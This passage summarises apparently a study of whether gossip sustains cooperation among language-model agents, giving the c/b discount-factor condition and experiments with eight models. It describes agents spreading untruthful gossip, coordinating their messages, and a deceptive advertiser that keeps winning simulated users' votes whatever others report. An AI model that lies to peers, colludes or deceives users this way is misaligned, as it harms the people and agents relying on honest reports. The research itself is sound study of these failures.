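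Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end and agents value future rewards enough, with a discount factor of at least c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. If c is 1 and b is 4, the factor must be at least 0.25. But mutual refusal to help is also an equilibrium, and cooperation breaks down if every recipient lies.

In experiments with eight models, agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Cooperation also survived untruthful gossip and groups of agents that coordinated their messages, because agents compared public messages with their own experience and discounted unreliable ones. In this system, a false accuser has to convince many separate agents, and the accused can keep cooperating and earn better reports, which an agent removed by a false report cannot do.

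The protection depends on agents having relevant experience of their own. In a large population, most will never have met either the accuser or the accused, so they have little to check a message against. Gossip also can't stop an agent that doesn't need anyone's help. In the marketing environment, a deceptive advertiser would keep collecting votes from the simulated users no matter what the other marketers said about it.
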